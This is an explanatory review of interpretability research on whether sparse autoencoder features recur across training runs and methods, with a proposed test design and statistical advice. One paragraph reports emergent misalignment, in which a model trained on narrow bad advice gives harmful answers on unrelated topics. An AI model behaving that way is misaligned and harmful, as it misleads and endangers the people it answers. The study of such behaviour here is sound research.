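A latent can be unique even when every run represents the same information. Suppose a network uses a plane, which one SAE covers with directions at 0°, 120° and 240° and another covers with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can produce any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of two of its directions. The highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is $\cos 60^\circ = 0.5$, so all six latents count as unique at a threshold of 0.7. Ablating all three latents of either SAE would remove the same plane.

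Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that unstable latents from different runs lie in overlapping regions. The effective rank of the unstable latents, a measure of how many dimensions their directions spread over, was 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with 80–81% for an equal number of stable latents. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also accounted for another run's unstable latents nearly as well as for its own. Regions of this size would overlap a good deal by chance, but a classifier that learned to recognise unstable latents from one SAE's decoder directions worked about as well on another SAE, which is further evidence that the overlap is real.

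The researchers reproduced the pattern in artificial data with 80 features pointing in unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, whereas latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A latent without a counterpart in other runs may therefore be one run's way of dividing up something that all runs contain, though the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in GPT-2 has the same origin.

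### When the most damaging latents are unique

Another experiment seems to show the reverse. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on ten language models. They ranked the latents by importance, measured by how much next-token loss rose when they set each latent to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. Removing a single latent could raise GPT-2's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, by 17%.

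Delisle and Tan trace this result to massive activations, although it looks like strong evidence that models depend on features that a second run misses. Massive activations are enormous values that a few coordinates take at a few tokens, often including the first. Later attention heads attend heavily to these tokens, largely regardless of their meaning. The values are so large that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along the first principal component (PC1). An SAE therefore has to reconstruct PC1 very accurately, but the TopK rule limits only how many latents are active, and many different sets of latents can achieve that accuracy.

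For example, let PC1 be $(1, 0, 0)$ and the activation $(10, 0, 0)$. Two runs could rebuild it as

$$\text{Run 1:}\quad 10\,(0.5,\ 0.87,\ 0) + 10\,(0.5,\ -0.87,\ 0) = (10, 0, 0)$$
$$\text{Run 2:}\quad 10\,(0.5,\ 0,\ 0.87) + 10\,(0.5,\ 0,\ -0.87) = (10, 0, 0)$$

Every latent in the first run has a cosine of 0.25 with every latent in the second, so all four count as unique. Within each run, the parts of the latents perpendicular to PC1 cancel. If we ablate the second latent of the first run, the activation becomes $(5, 8.7, 0)$. This halves the PC1 component but also leaves 8.7 along a coordinate that was zero before.

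Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. Tiles made up about 1% of the latents that fire but accounted for 2 to 66 times that share of the total importance, depending on the model. To find the source of the damage from ablation, they took the 50 most important latents and removed only the part of each latent's contribution that is perpendicular to PC1. This preserved the reconstruction of PC1 but still caused 88–100% of the damage from full ablation in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models. Most of a tile's apparent importance therefore seems to arise because ablating it disrupts the cancellation, not because the network uses that particular direction.

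The results differ when the latents are removed together. Delisle and Tan removed all 50 at once in Qwen-2.5-7B, and the loss rose by 5.65. Removing only the latents' components along PC1 raised it by 4.43, and removing only the components perpendicular to PC1 raised it by 1.98. So Qwen depends heavily on PC1, but all the runs share PC1, and only the way each SAE divides it is unique.

### The ranking without the first principal component

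Delisle and Tan tried two corrections. In the first, which they call bypass, they subtracted the PC1 component from the activations, trained the SAE on the rest, and added PC1 back to the reconstruction. In the second, they left the SAE unchanged but dropped from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01. The table shows the percentage of latents that have a counterpart in another run.

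| Model | Variance along PC1 | All latents | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned latents dropped | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |

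In every model where the top 50 latents had been less reproducible than the rest, bypass raised the top 50's sharing rate from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Dropping the aligned latents is the more informative test because it requires no retraining. It removes at most 4% of the latents, and the most important of those left are nearly all shared and have much smaller effects. In GPT-2, ablating one of the new top 50 raises the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50.

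The type of ablation also matters. Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's activity, wherever it fired, with a nonzero value the same latent takes elsewhere, instead of setting it to zero. When latents were ranked using this ablation, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 were shared, without any correction for PC1. The change helped less in Pythia-1.4B, where 27.5% were shared. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, leaving each text's first token out of the loss raised the sharing rate from 5.5% to 70%.

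The training objective also affects which important latents look unique. Adding a small penalty on the total activity of the latents discourages rebuilding PC1 from pieces that partly cancel. In GPT-2, this raised the sharing rate of the top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error and the number of active latents changed by less than 1%.

### How the two results fit together

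Gerasimov and colleagues drew unstable latents at random, whereas Delisle and Tan looked at the very top of a ranking, where tiles are concentrated. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs had about 65 tiles each, and doubling the dictionary size hardly changed that number. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs had 16,384 latents, of which about 1,600 were unstable. If these SAEs also had 65 tiles each, only about 4% of a random draw of unstable latents would be tiles.

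Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs may have contained fewer such features. They explained 89% of the variance, while Delisle and Tan's explained 99.6% in GPT-2 but only 86% of the variance outside PC1. The 89% is much closer to 86%, which suggests that PC1 did not dominate the activations in Gerasimov and colleagues' study, perhaps because of how the researchers normalised them. The studies also used different layers and dictionary sizes, so this is only an inference.

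Over the whole dictionary, the two studies found effects in the same direction. Delisle and Tan found that more important latents reappear slightly more often in every model, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19. These correlations are too weak to judge a single latent's importance by whether it reappears. Average loss is also a poor measure of a rare latent's importance. If a latent fires on 0.1% of tokens and ablating it raises the loss by 0.5 on each of them, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. Paulo and Belrose found the latents that fire least often tend to have no counterpart in any other run, so a ranking by average loss would miss many unique latents that matter in a few contexts.

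Delisle and Tan tested the latents on subject-verb agreement. From each model's top 50, they selected the five latents that best switched a model's preference between "is" and "are" when their activities were copied from a sentence whose subject had the other number. An edit succeeded if it switched the verb and a control edit, copied from a sentence where only a distracting noun had changed, did not.

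The original top 50 latents never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Dropping the PC1-aligned latents raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where tiles matter less, both lists reached about 65%. Replacing the chosen latents with their counterparts from another run changed the success rates by at most 0.5 percentage points, so latents with similar directions also had similar effects on the verb.

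So the tiles had a large effect on the loss but did not give control over agreement. But the experiment separates latents by their alignment with PC1, not by whether they are unique, so it doesn't show whether a search of all the unmatched latents would find some that affect agreement.

### Latents shared by a probe and a gradient ranking

Tiwari and colleagues' truth-probe experiment also found larger effects for shared features, but there "shared" describes latents from the same SAE that rank high both in alignment with the probe and in how sensitive Gemma's answer is to them. Ablating these latents flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on the set's size, compared with about 6% for probe-only latents and 1% for random ones.

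Part of this difference follows from how they chose the sets. If $M$ is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", ablating latent $i$ changes it by approximately

$$-z_i\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}$$

The shared set contains latents with a large average derivative, and the probe-only set excludes them, so we should expect the shared set to flip more answers even if probe alignment were irrelevant. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared set against 8.5% for the probe-only set. Splitting the statements guards against overfitting to particular ones, but the shared set still has the advantage of larger derivatives.

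Selecting latents by gradient can't fully explain the results, because ablating the 16 latents with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers. Ablating a latent with a large gradient does nothing if the latent is inactive. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the overlap between the lists retains latents that are both active and aligned with the probe. However, neither list accounts for activity, so whether the overlapping latents are active would need a separate check.

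Tiwari and colleagues used a third method of choosing latents, which doesn't rely on the gradient. They trained a sparse mask to reproduce the probe's score from the latents' activities, without using the model's answers. Ablating the mask's top 16 latents flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 12.1% for the shared set in the same comparison and 18.1% for removing the entire probe direction. Ablating the 16 latents best aligned with the probe flipped only 6.1%, even though it removed more than twice as much of the activation's length as ablating the shared set. The probe was therefore a reasonable guide to the latents that affect the model's answers once the researchers took activity into account.

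The number of latents ablated also changes the result. Ablating 96 shared latents flipped 31% of answers, but ablating all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked ones push the answer the other way. These results don't test whether an SAE's latents do something that another decomposition's features can't, since the probe-only and shared latents come from the same dictionary.

### Latents that seem exclusive to one model

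Researchers also look for unique features when they compare a model before and after further training. They can do this with a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once. Each latent has one activity $z_j$ but two decoder directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ for the original model and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ for the version trained to hold conversations. If the base direction has a norm near zero, the latent appears to exist only in the chat model.

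Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that the usual sparsity penalty can create this appearance. The penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_j z_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

A latent can wrongly appear exclusive to the chat model in two ways. The first, complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1, and its concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss for a direction of length $s$ and a concept of strength $b$ is $(b - s)^2 + 0.4s$. The length that minimizes this loss is 0.8 for the chat model and exactly 0 for the base model, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model even though both models have the concept.

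The second problem, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones that fire together. With an activity of 5 and directions of length 1, the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is $5(1 + 1) = 10$ for a shared latent and $5 + 5 = 10$ for a chat-only latent plus a base-only latent. A TopK-style rule discourages such duplicates because the pair would use two of the limited number of active latents.

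To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \|\beta\, z_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\|^2$$

The coefficient $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ comes from the same calculation on the chat model's activations. A ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction reveals decoupling. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder had 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, and most of them failed these tests. A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which does not penalise the lengths, mostly avoided both problems.

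They followed this with a causal check. They took the base model's activation, added the contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Minder and colleagues tested how much of the difference between the base and chat models a set of latents contains by measuring how close adding the set brings the output to the chat model's normal predictions. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 latents that looked most exclusive to the chat model and split them in half. Near the start of a response, the more exclusive half reduced the KL divergence by 50% and the other half by 6%. For the standard crosscoder, the latents that looked most exclusive did no better than the others, as we would expect if many of them were already present in the base model and adding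 them only duplicated them. When Minder and colleagues ranked the standard crosscoder's latents by their corrected measure instead, the top half did almost as well as its BatchTopK counterpart.

The check confirms that the corrected measures find latents that contribute to the difference between the models. It doesn't show that exclusivity is the reason, because the latents in the two halves may differ in how often or how strongly they fire, even though the halves are equal in number. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the template tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A simpler intervention, copying the chat model's whole activation at those tokens alone, brought the predictions at least as close to normal as adding the more exclusive half of the latents.

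These latents are unique to a model rather than a method, because Minder and colleagues used one method on two models, whereas a comparison of SAEs with PCA or ICA uses two methods on one model. Minder and colleagues also can't tell whether a chat-only latent is a new direction or an old one that now fires in different contexts. But the same mistake is possible when comparing methods, because a feature that one dictionary lacks as a single unit may still be present in a combination of its other features or in its reconstruction error.

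### Evidence from two methods on one model

Liu and Han directly compared the directions found by ICA and SAEs. For each ICA component in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, they found the closest decoder direction in a public SAE for the same layer. Most components had a moderate match, but some had almost none. One GPT-2 component, which they labelled "Water, Removed", had a best cosine similarity of only 0.10 among more than 29,000 latents, lower than the 0.15 or so that a random direction would typically reach among that many random directions. The closest SAE latent was also inactive on the text where the component was strongest.

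Such components are good candidates for features that ICA finds and SAEs miss. However, Liu and Han chose the features most associated with a topic for their ablation test, whether or not those features had a counterpart in the other method. ICA's advantage in small ablations could therefore have come from the unmatched components or from cleaner versions of the matched ones.

None of these experiments compares the effects of features that only one method finds with the effects of equally active features that two methods share. There is therefore very little direct evidence that unique features have distinct effects. The comparisons between seeds give some reason to doubt that such features would matter much on average, but they compare runs of the same method, and a different method could miss something that every SAE finds.

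The weekday circle in Mistral 7B perhaps comes closest to a positive case, because only the SAE's version carried over from layer 8 to layer 6. But the result covers one plane in one model, and a circle fitted directly at layer 6 would probably have worked there too.

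## A test design that answers all three views

The missing experiment would patch features that only one method finds, patch equally active features that both methods find, and check how well the other method can reproduce each effect. In a test of the claim that an SAE finds features that affect subject-verb agreement in ways that PCA misses, the SAE is method A and PCA is method B. The same steps work for any two methods.

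### The procedure

1. Write down the predicted behaviour. The prediction should name the output, the direction of the change and the smallest difference that would matter, and say which result would count against the claim.
2. Split the data three ways. Fit both decompositions on the first part, choose features on the second, and run every reported intervention on the third.
3. Sort the chosen SAE features into unique and shared ones by their directions, without looking at their effects. Leave out latents aligned with the first principal component, which can look both unique and important for the wrong reasons. Pair each unique feature with a shared one that fires about as often and as strongly.
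4. Find the combination of $k$ PCA directions that comes closest to each feature, for shared features as well as unique ones.
5. Patch each feature and its approximation at the same tokens, scaled so that both disturb the model's predictions equally on neutral prompts.
6. Run three reference interventions at the same place: random directions, the closest approximation from a second SAE trained with another seed, and whole-state patching.
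7. Measure the predicted effect, the effect on other behaviours and the coherence of the output.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 with new SAE seeds.

The first two steps guard against explanations that fit only the data that suggested them. Noël logged predictions and decision rules before most runs but still withdrew five claims during the project. Explanations that were statistically significant on 96 text sequences and held up across subsets of them failed on 384 sequences. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes splitting the data three ways for SAEs on two small Pythia models, with 60% for training, 20% for labelling features and 20% for interventions. Guo and colleagues chose latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755.

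Step 5 lets the experimenter strengthen PCA's approximation, because someone using PCA could also apply a larger intervention. For example, suppose later layers respond only to movement along the SAE feature itself, and the approximation has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. At its natural length, the approximation has $0.6^2 = 0.36$ times the feature's effect, but scaled to the feature's length, it has 0.6 times the effect. The natural length is still the right choice for finding which part of a feature produces its effect.

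For side effects, *Null Controls* offers a simple score. If $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in prediction loss on tokens that express the feature's concept, and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the rise on all other tokens, then

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}]}$$

where SE is the standard error. An ablation supports the label if $S$ is above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ is positive. Of 405 features that fired unusually often before a particular token, 45% passed. The controls were features with similar activity but different labels, and only 0.5% of them passed. So the labels carried real information about effects, although more than half of the labelled features still failed.

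*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a side effect that the main measure would miss. Training a language model on narrow bad advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. When Nadaf removed a low-dimensional subspace from the activations throughout such training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. But the edit also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. In Nadaf's scoring, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Without the coherence threshold, an intervention that made the model produce nonsense could look like one that changed its values.

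### The difference of differences

Let $E_U$ be the average effect of the unique features and $E_{U \to B}$ the average effect of their best approximations from method B. Let $E_S$ and $E_{S \to B}$ be the same quantities for the shared features. The estimate is

$$D = (E_U - E_{U \to B}) - (E_S - E_{S \to B})$$

Approximations lose something even when both methods have found the same feature. Subtracting the second bracket removes this ordinary loss and leaves the extra loss for unique features.

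Here is an example with invented numbers, where an effect is the share of test prompts on which the patch switches the verb as predicted. Unique features switch 0.30 of the verbs and their PCA approximations 0.12. Shared features switch 0.28 and their approximations 0.27. Then

$$D = (0.30 - 0.12) - (0.28 - 0.27) = 0.18 - 0.01 = 0.17$$

Whole-state patching has a switch rate of 0.50, which is the largest effect that an ordinary change of input produces at this site. The unique features have 60% of that effect, so there is no excess effect to explain.

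The shared and unique features need to have similar effects before they are approximated. If the shared features switched only a 0.05 fraction of the verbs, approximating them could lower that fraction by at most 0.05, to zero, and $D$ would be large mainly because the unique features were stronger.

A $D$ of 0.17 doesn't show that PCA is at fault, since a second SAE might miss the same features. The experimenter can check by recalculating $D$ with the second SAE in place of PCA. If its approximations switch 0.26 for unique features and 0.27 for shared ones (again invented), $D$ falls to 0.03, and most of the 0.17 reflects a difference between the methods. If they switch only 0.13 for the unique features, $D$ is 0.16. The features would then be peculiar to one training run, and the result would be almost no evidence about how SAEs compare with PCA.

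### What each pattern of results would mean

All the numbers in this table are invented, and whole-state patching has an effect of 0.50 in every row.

| Unique | PCA version | Shared | PCA version | $D$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.17 | PCA misses an effect that the SAE finds, provided a second SAE does not miss it too |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 | PCA lacks the feature as a single unit but can produce its effect by combining directions |
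| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 | PCA approximates every feature badly, so the sorting into unique and shared is not informative |
| 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 | The unique features do little for this behaviour |
| 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.41 | The unique patches do more than replacing the whole activation, so the intervention may create part of the effect |
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.27 | −0.09 | PCA's version works better, perhaps because the SAE feature includes something that opposes the effect |

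Three of these rows have a $D$ of about zero for different reasons, so a report should give all four averages. The fourth row should also be compared with the results for random directions. If random directions also switch 0.04 of the verbs, there is no sign that the unique features do anything specific.

### What would change each side's mind

Someone who thinks a successful intervention is enough needs only the first number, 0.30, measured on new prompts. A $D$ of zero would not matter to them, because the PCA version would be another way to cause the same change. They should give up the claim about a feature if the patch doesn't switch the verb in the third part of the data, or if it changes unrelated behaviour just as much. They would have reason to adopt a stricter standard if random directions also switched about 0.30 of the verbs, because the label would then have added nothing to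 the prediction.

Someone who holds the comparative view would look for a $D$ above the threshold set in step 1 and clearly above the figure for a second SAE. If PCA's approximations catch up with the SAE, they should conclude that the SAE was unnecessary for this behaviour.

People who hold the third view require more, and a comparison with PCA gives them a particular reason for suspicion. The part of an SAE feature that the top $k$ principal components leave out lies along directions where activations vary less, which is where a dormant pathway is likely to be.

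The experimenter can check for this with little effort by measuring how much of the real difference between the activations for the singular and plural sentences lies along the part of the feature that PCA lacks. If the patch moves the activation much further along that part than the real difference does, it is producing a change that the inputs don't. Someone who holds the third view should be persuaded if the real difference along that part is large enough, ablating it on ordinary sentences makes agreement worse, and the experimenter can identify earlier components that write to it and later ones that read from it. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same distinction between a claim about what a manipulation does and an explanation of the unmodified computation.

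### Counting features and seeds

With 40 unique features, 200 prompts for each and five SAE seeds, the experimenter runs 40,000 patches of unique features. They are far from 40,000 independent observations, because patches of the same feature tend to succeed or fail together, and so do features from the same SAE. If $S$ is the number of seeds, $F$ the features per seed and $P$ the prompts per feature, the variance of an average effect is roughly

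$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{feature}}^2}{SF} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{SFP}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance at that level. More prompts reduce only the last term. The formula assumes separate prompts for every feature, and reusing prompts adds another source of correlation.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) avoids the problem by treating the seed as the unit and taking the difference between methods within each seed. The same approach works here. Suppose five seeds give values of $D$ of 0.21, 0.14, 0.19, 0.10 and 0.21 (invented). Their mean is 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.23. With only five seeds, though, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, however large the effect, because it uses only the signs and ranks of the differences. With six seeds it can reach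 0.031.

Features with the same label also need to be grouped. *Null Controls* grouped features by concept, and its interval for the 45-point difference between labelled features and controls ran from 29 to 58 points, about three times as wide as it would be for 405 independent features.

New SAE seeds show how the result varies between SAEs trained on one language model, but not whether another training run of the language model would have the same features. Nobody can check this for most models, because the developers released only one run. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) recommends the Pythia suite and OLMo 2 as options for studying such questions.

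### Testing thousands of features

The estimate $D$ is tested only once, so it needs no correction for the number of features behind it. The experimenter does need a correction to name the individual features that have an effect. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses the example of an SAE with 32,000 latents. If none of them had an effect, about 1,600 would still pass a threshold of $p < 0.05$.

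The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries to a chosen level $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,q}{m}$$

and keeps the first $i$ features. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, so overlapping latents call for some caution. Guo and colleagues applied the procedure within each task when they selected latents by an activation-based score. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* instead uses knockoffs, artificial copies that imitate the correlations among the features but carry no extra information about the outcome. A real feature counts as a discovery only if it clearly beats its copy. Both procedures control errors in whatever quantity the experimenter tests. If that quantity is a correlation with a label, the surviving features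 still need an intervention.

Using too few random directions can also make a correction for multiple tests impossible to pass. With $B$ random directions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 draws are enough to get below 0.05, which is sufficient for one claim. For 1,000 features, a Bonferroni correction (dividing 0.05 by the number of tests) would need at least 19,999 draws per feature. It is usually more practical to shortlist a few dozen features on the second part of the data and test only those on the third.

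### No detected effect and evidence of none

A $D$ that does not differ significantly from zero may mean that PCA misses nothing, or that the experiment was too small to tell. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends an equivalence test in this case. The researcher sets a margin beforehand, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The data support equivalence at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for $D$ lies within that margin of zero.

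Suppose the margin is 0.05 and two experiments, each with five seeds, find $D = 0.01$ (also invented). In one, the standard error is 0.015 and the 90% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.04, which is good evidence that any difference is negligible. In the other, the standard error is 0.06 and the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.14, so it can't rule out a difference almost as large as the 0.17 in the main example.

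*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin the data support, about 0.04 in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second, so readers can apply their own standard. A test against zero would have been of little use, because with more than 11,000 paired trials even a trivial effect would have been statistically significant.

A narrow interval around zero is convincing only if the test could have detected a real effect. *Null Controls* checked this by ablating directions built from the gradient of the concept token's logit, which should affect that token. In Pythia-160M, the test detected an effect for 90% of these directions. In Pythia-410M, ablating them often had the wrong relative effect, so a failure to find effects for SAE features in that model would be hard to interpret. The pass rate also depended on the type of intervention. Across both models, 45% of the features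 passed when ablated, 65% passed when activated where they were normally silent, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends reading a negative result as "not established". The experiment has tested one intervention, at one site and strength, with one measure of the output, and the model may use the feature in a way the experiment didn't test. An equivalence test supports a stronger statement about $D$ under those conditions, but that statement doesn't extend to other sites or behaviours.

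### DecodeShare and its falsification criteria

In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stated in advance what would count against their hypotheses. A language model processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates its answer one token at a time (decoding). They hypothesised that decoding depends on a small subspace that many tasks share. ("Shared" here means between tasks, not between decompositions.) To find it, they ran PCA on decoding activations pooled from several tasks and kept the directions that carried at least 0.1% of the retained variance in every task.

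They set three conditions for rejecting parts of the hypothesis:

- Scrambled data contain about as many shared directions as the real data.
- Removing the subspace does no more harm than removing matched directions that are not shared.
- A subspace estimated from prefill activations has a comparable effect when removed during decoding.

With the last condition, the claim becomes that PCA on decoding activations (method A) finds effects that PCA on prefill activations (method B) misses.

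The evidence on the first condition is mostly favourable. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, 109 of 2,989 directions qualified across eight tasks, compared with almost none in the scrambled data. But with thirteen tasks, none qualified in that model. Requiring only eight of the thirteen tasks gave 35 directions, still more than chance. Shao and colleagues reasonably argue that one unusual task can prevent any direction from meeting the strict rule, but a criterion is easier to trust if it also specifies how many tasks must agree.

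The result for the second condition depends on the control and the strength. The table shows accuracy on commonsense questions, where the unmodified model scored 51.7%. At strength 1.0, both controls changed the activations by about as much on average as removing the shared subspace did. At 1.5, only the first control did. The second made a smaller change, apparently because no other directions were left to remove.

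| Strength | Shared subspace | Same number of other directions | Many more other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 21.7% | 47.8% | 54.0% |
| 1.5 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 50.9% |

At the normal strength, the shared subspace clearly matters more. At strength 1.5, the gap between it and the first control nearly disappears, but both edits then reverse the components they were meant to remove.

Restoring the shared component at every decoding step rescued all the answers that its removal had changed, in three models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because restoring the component at full strength puts back exactly what the ablation took out, so success was almost certain. Transplanting the component from a different question is more informative. At layer 10 of Llama-2, this rescued 133 of 169 answers, compared with 127 when the component came from the same question. The subspace therefore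 seems to carry something required to answer many questions, rather than the particular answer. This could even be a constant, because the ablation removes the average activity along these directions as well as the variation. Replacing the component with its average would test this.

Measuring coherence also helps to interpret a drop in accuracy. When the model wrote its own answers, removing the subspace lowered average accuracy over eight tasks from 27.4% to 15.1%. But the share of responses that ended properly also fell, from 90.8% to 45.3%, so unfinished answers may explain part of the loss. The researchers also had the model choose between given answers, using a subspace estimated without the tested task. Removing the subspace then lowered average accuracy from 40.1% to 33.9%, while the random control left it at 40.3%. This effect is smaller, but it is better evidence that the subspace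 affects which answer the model chooses.

The third condition produced conflicting results. In the main experiment, with 48 directions, removing the decoding subspace lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, while removing the prefill subspace had no real effect. A second experiment, with 126 directions, again used multiple-choice answers, on eight tasks. Removing the decoding subspace lowered accuracy by 19.0 points on average and removing the prefill subspace lowered it by 18.2, while removing random directions didn't lower it. On five of the eight tasks, removing the prefill subspace lowered accuracy about as much as removing the decoding subspace, or more. The number of directions doesn't seem to explain the conflict, because the two removals also had similar effects on most of these tasks with only 16 directions. But on maths problems where the model wrote out its answers, removing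 the decoding subspace lowered accuracy from 19.6% to 0.3%, while removing the prefill subspace lowered it only to 19.1%.

In the second experiment, the two subspaces had comparable effects on the multiple-choice tasks. By Shao and colleagues' own criterion, this result counts against the hypothesis, but they describe the experiment as further support for it. They had not specified how close the effects must be to count as comparable, or whether to judge the tasks separately or by their average.
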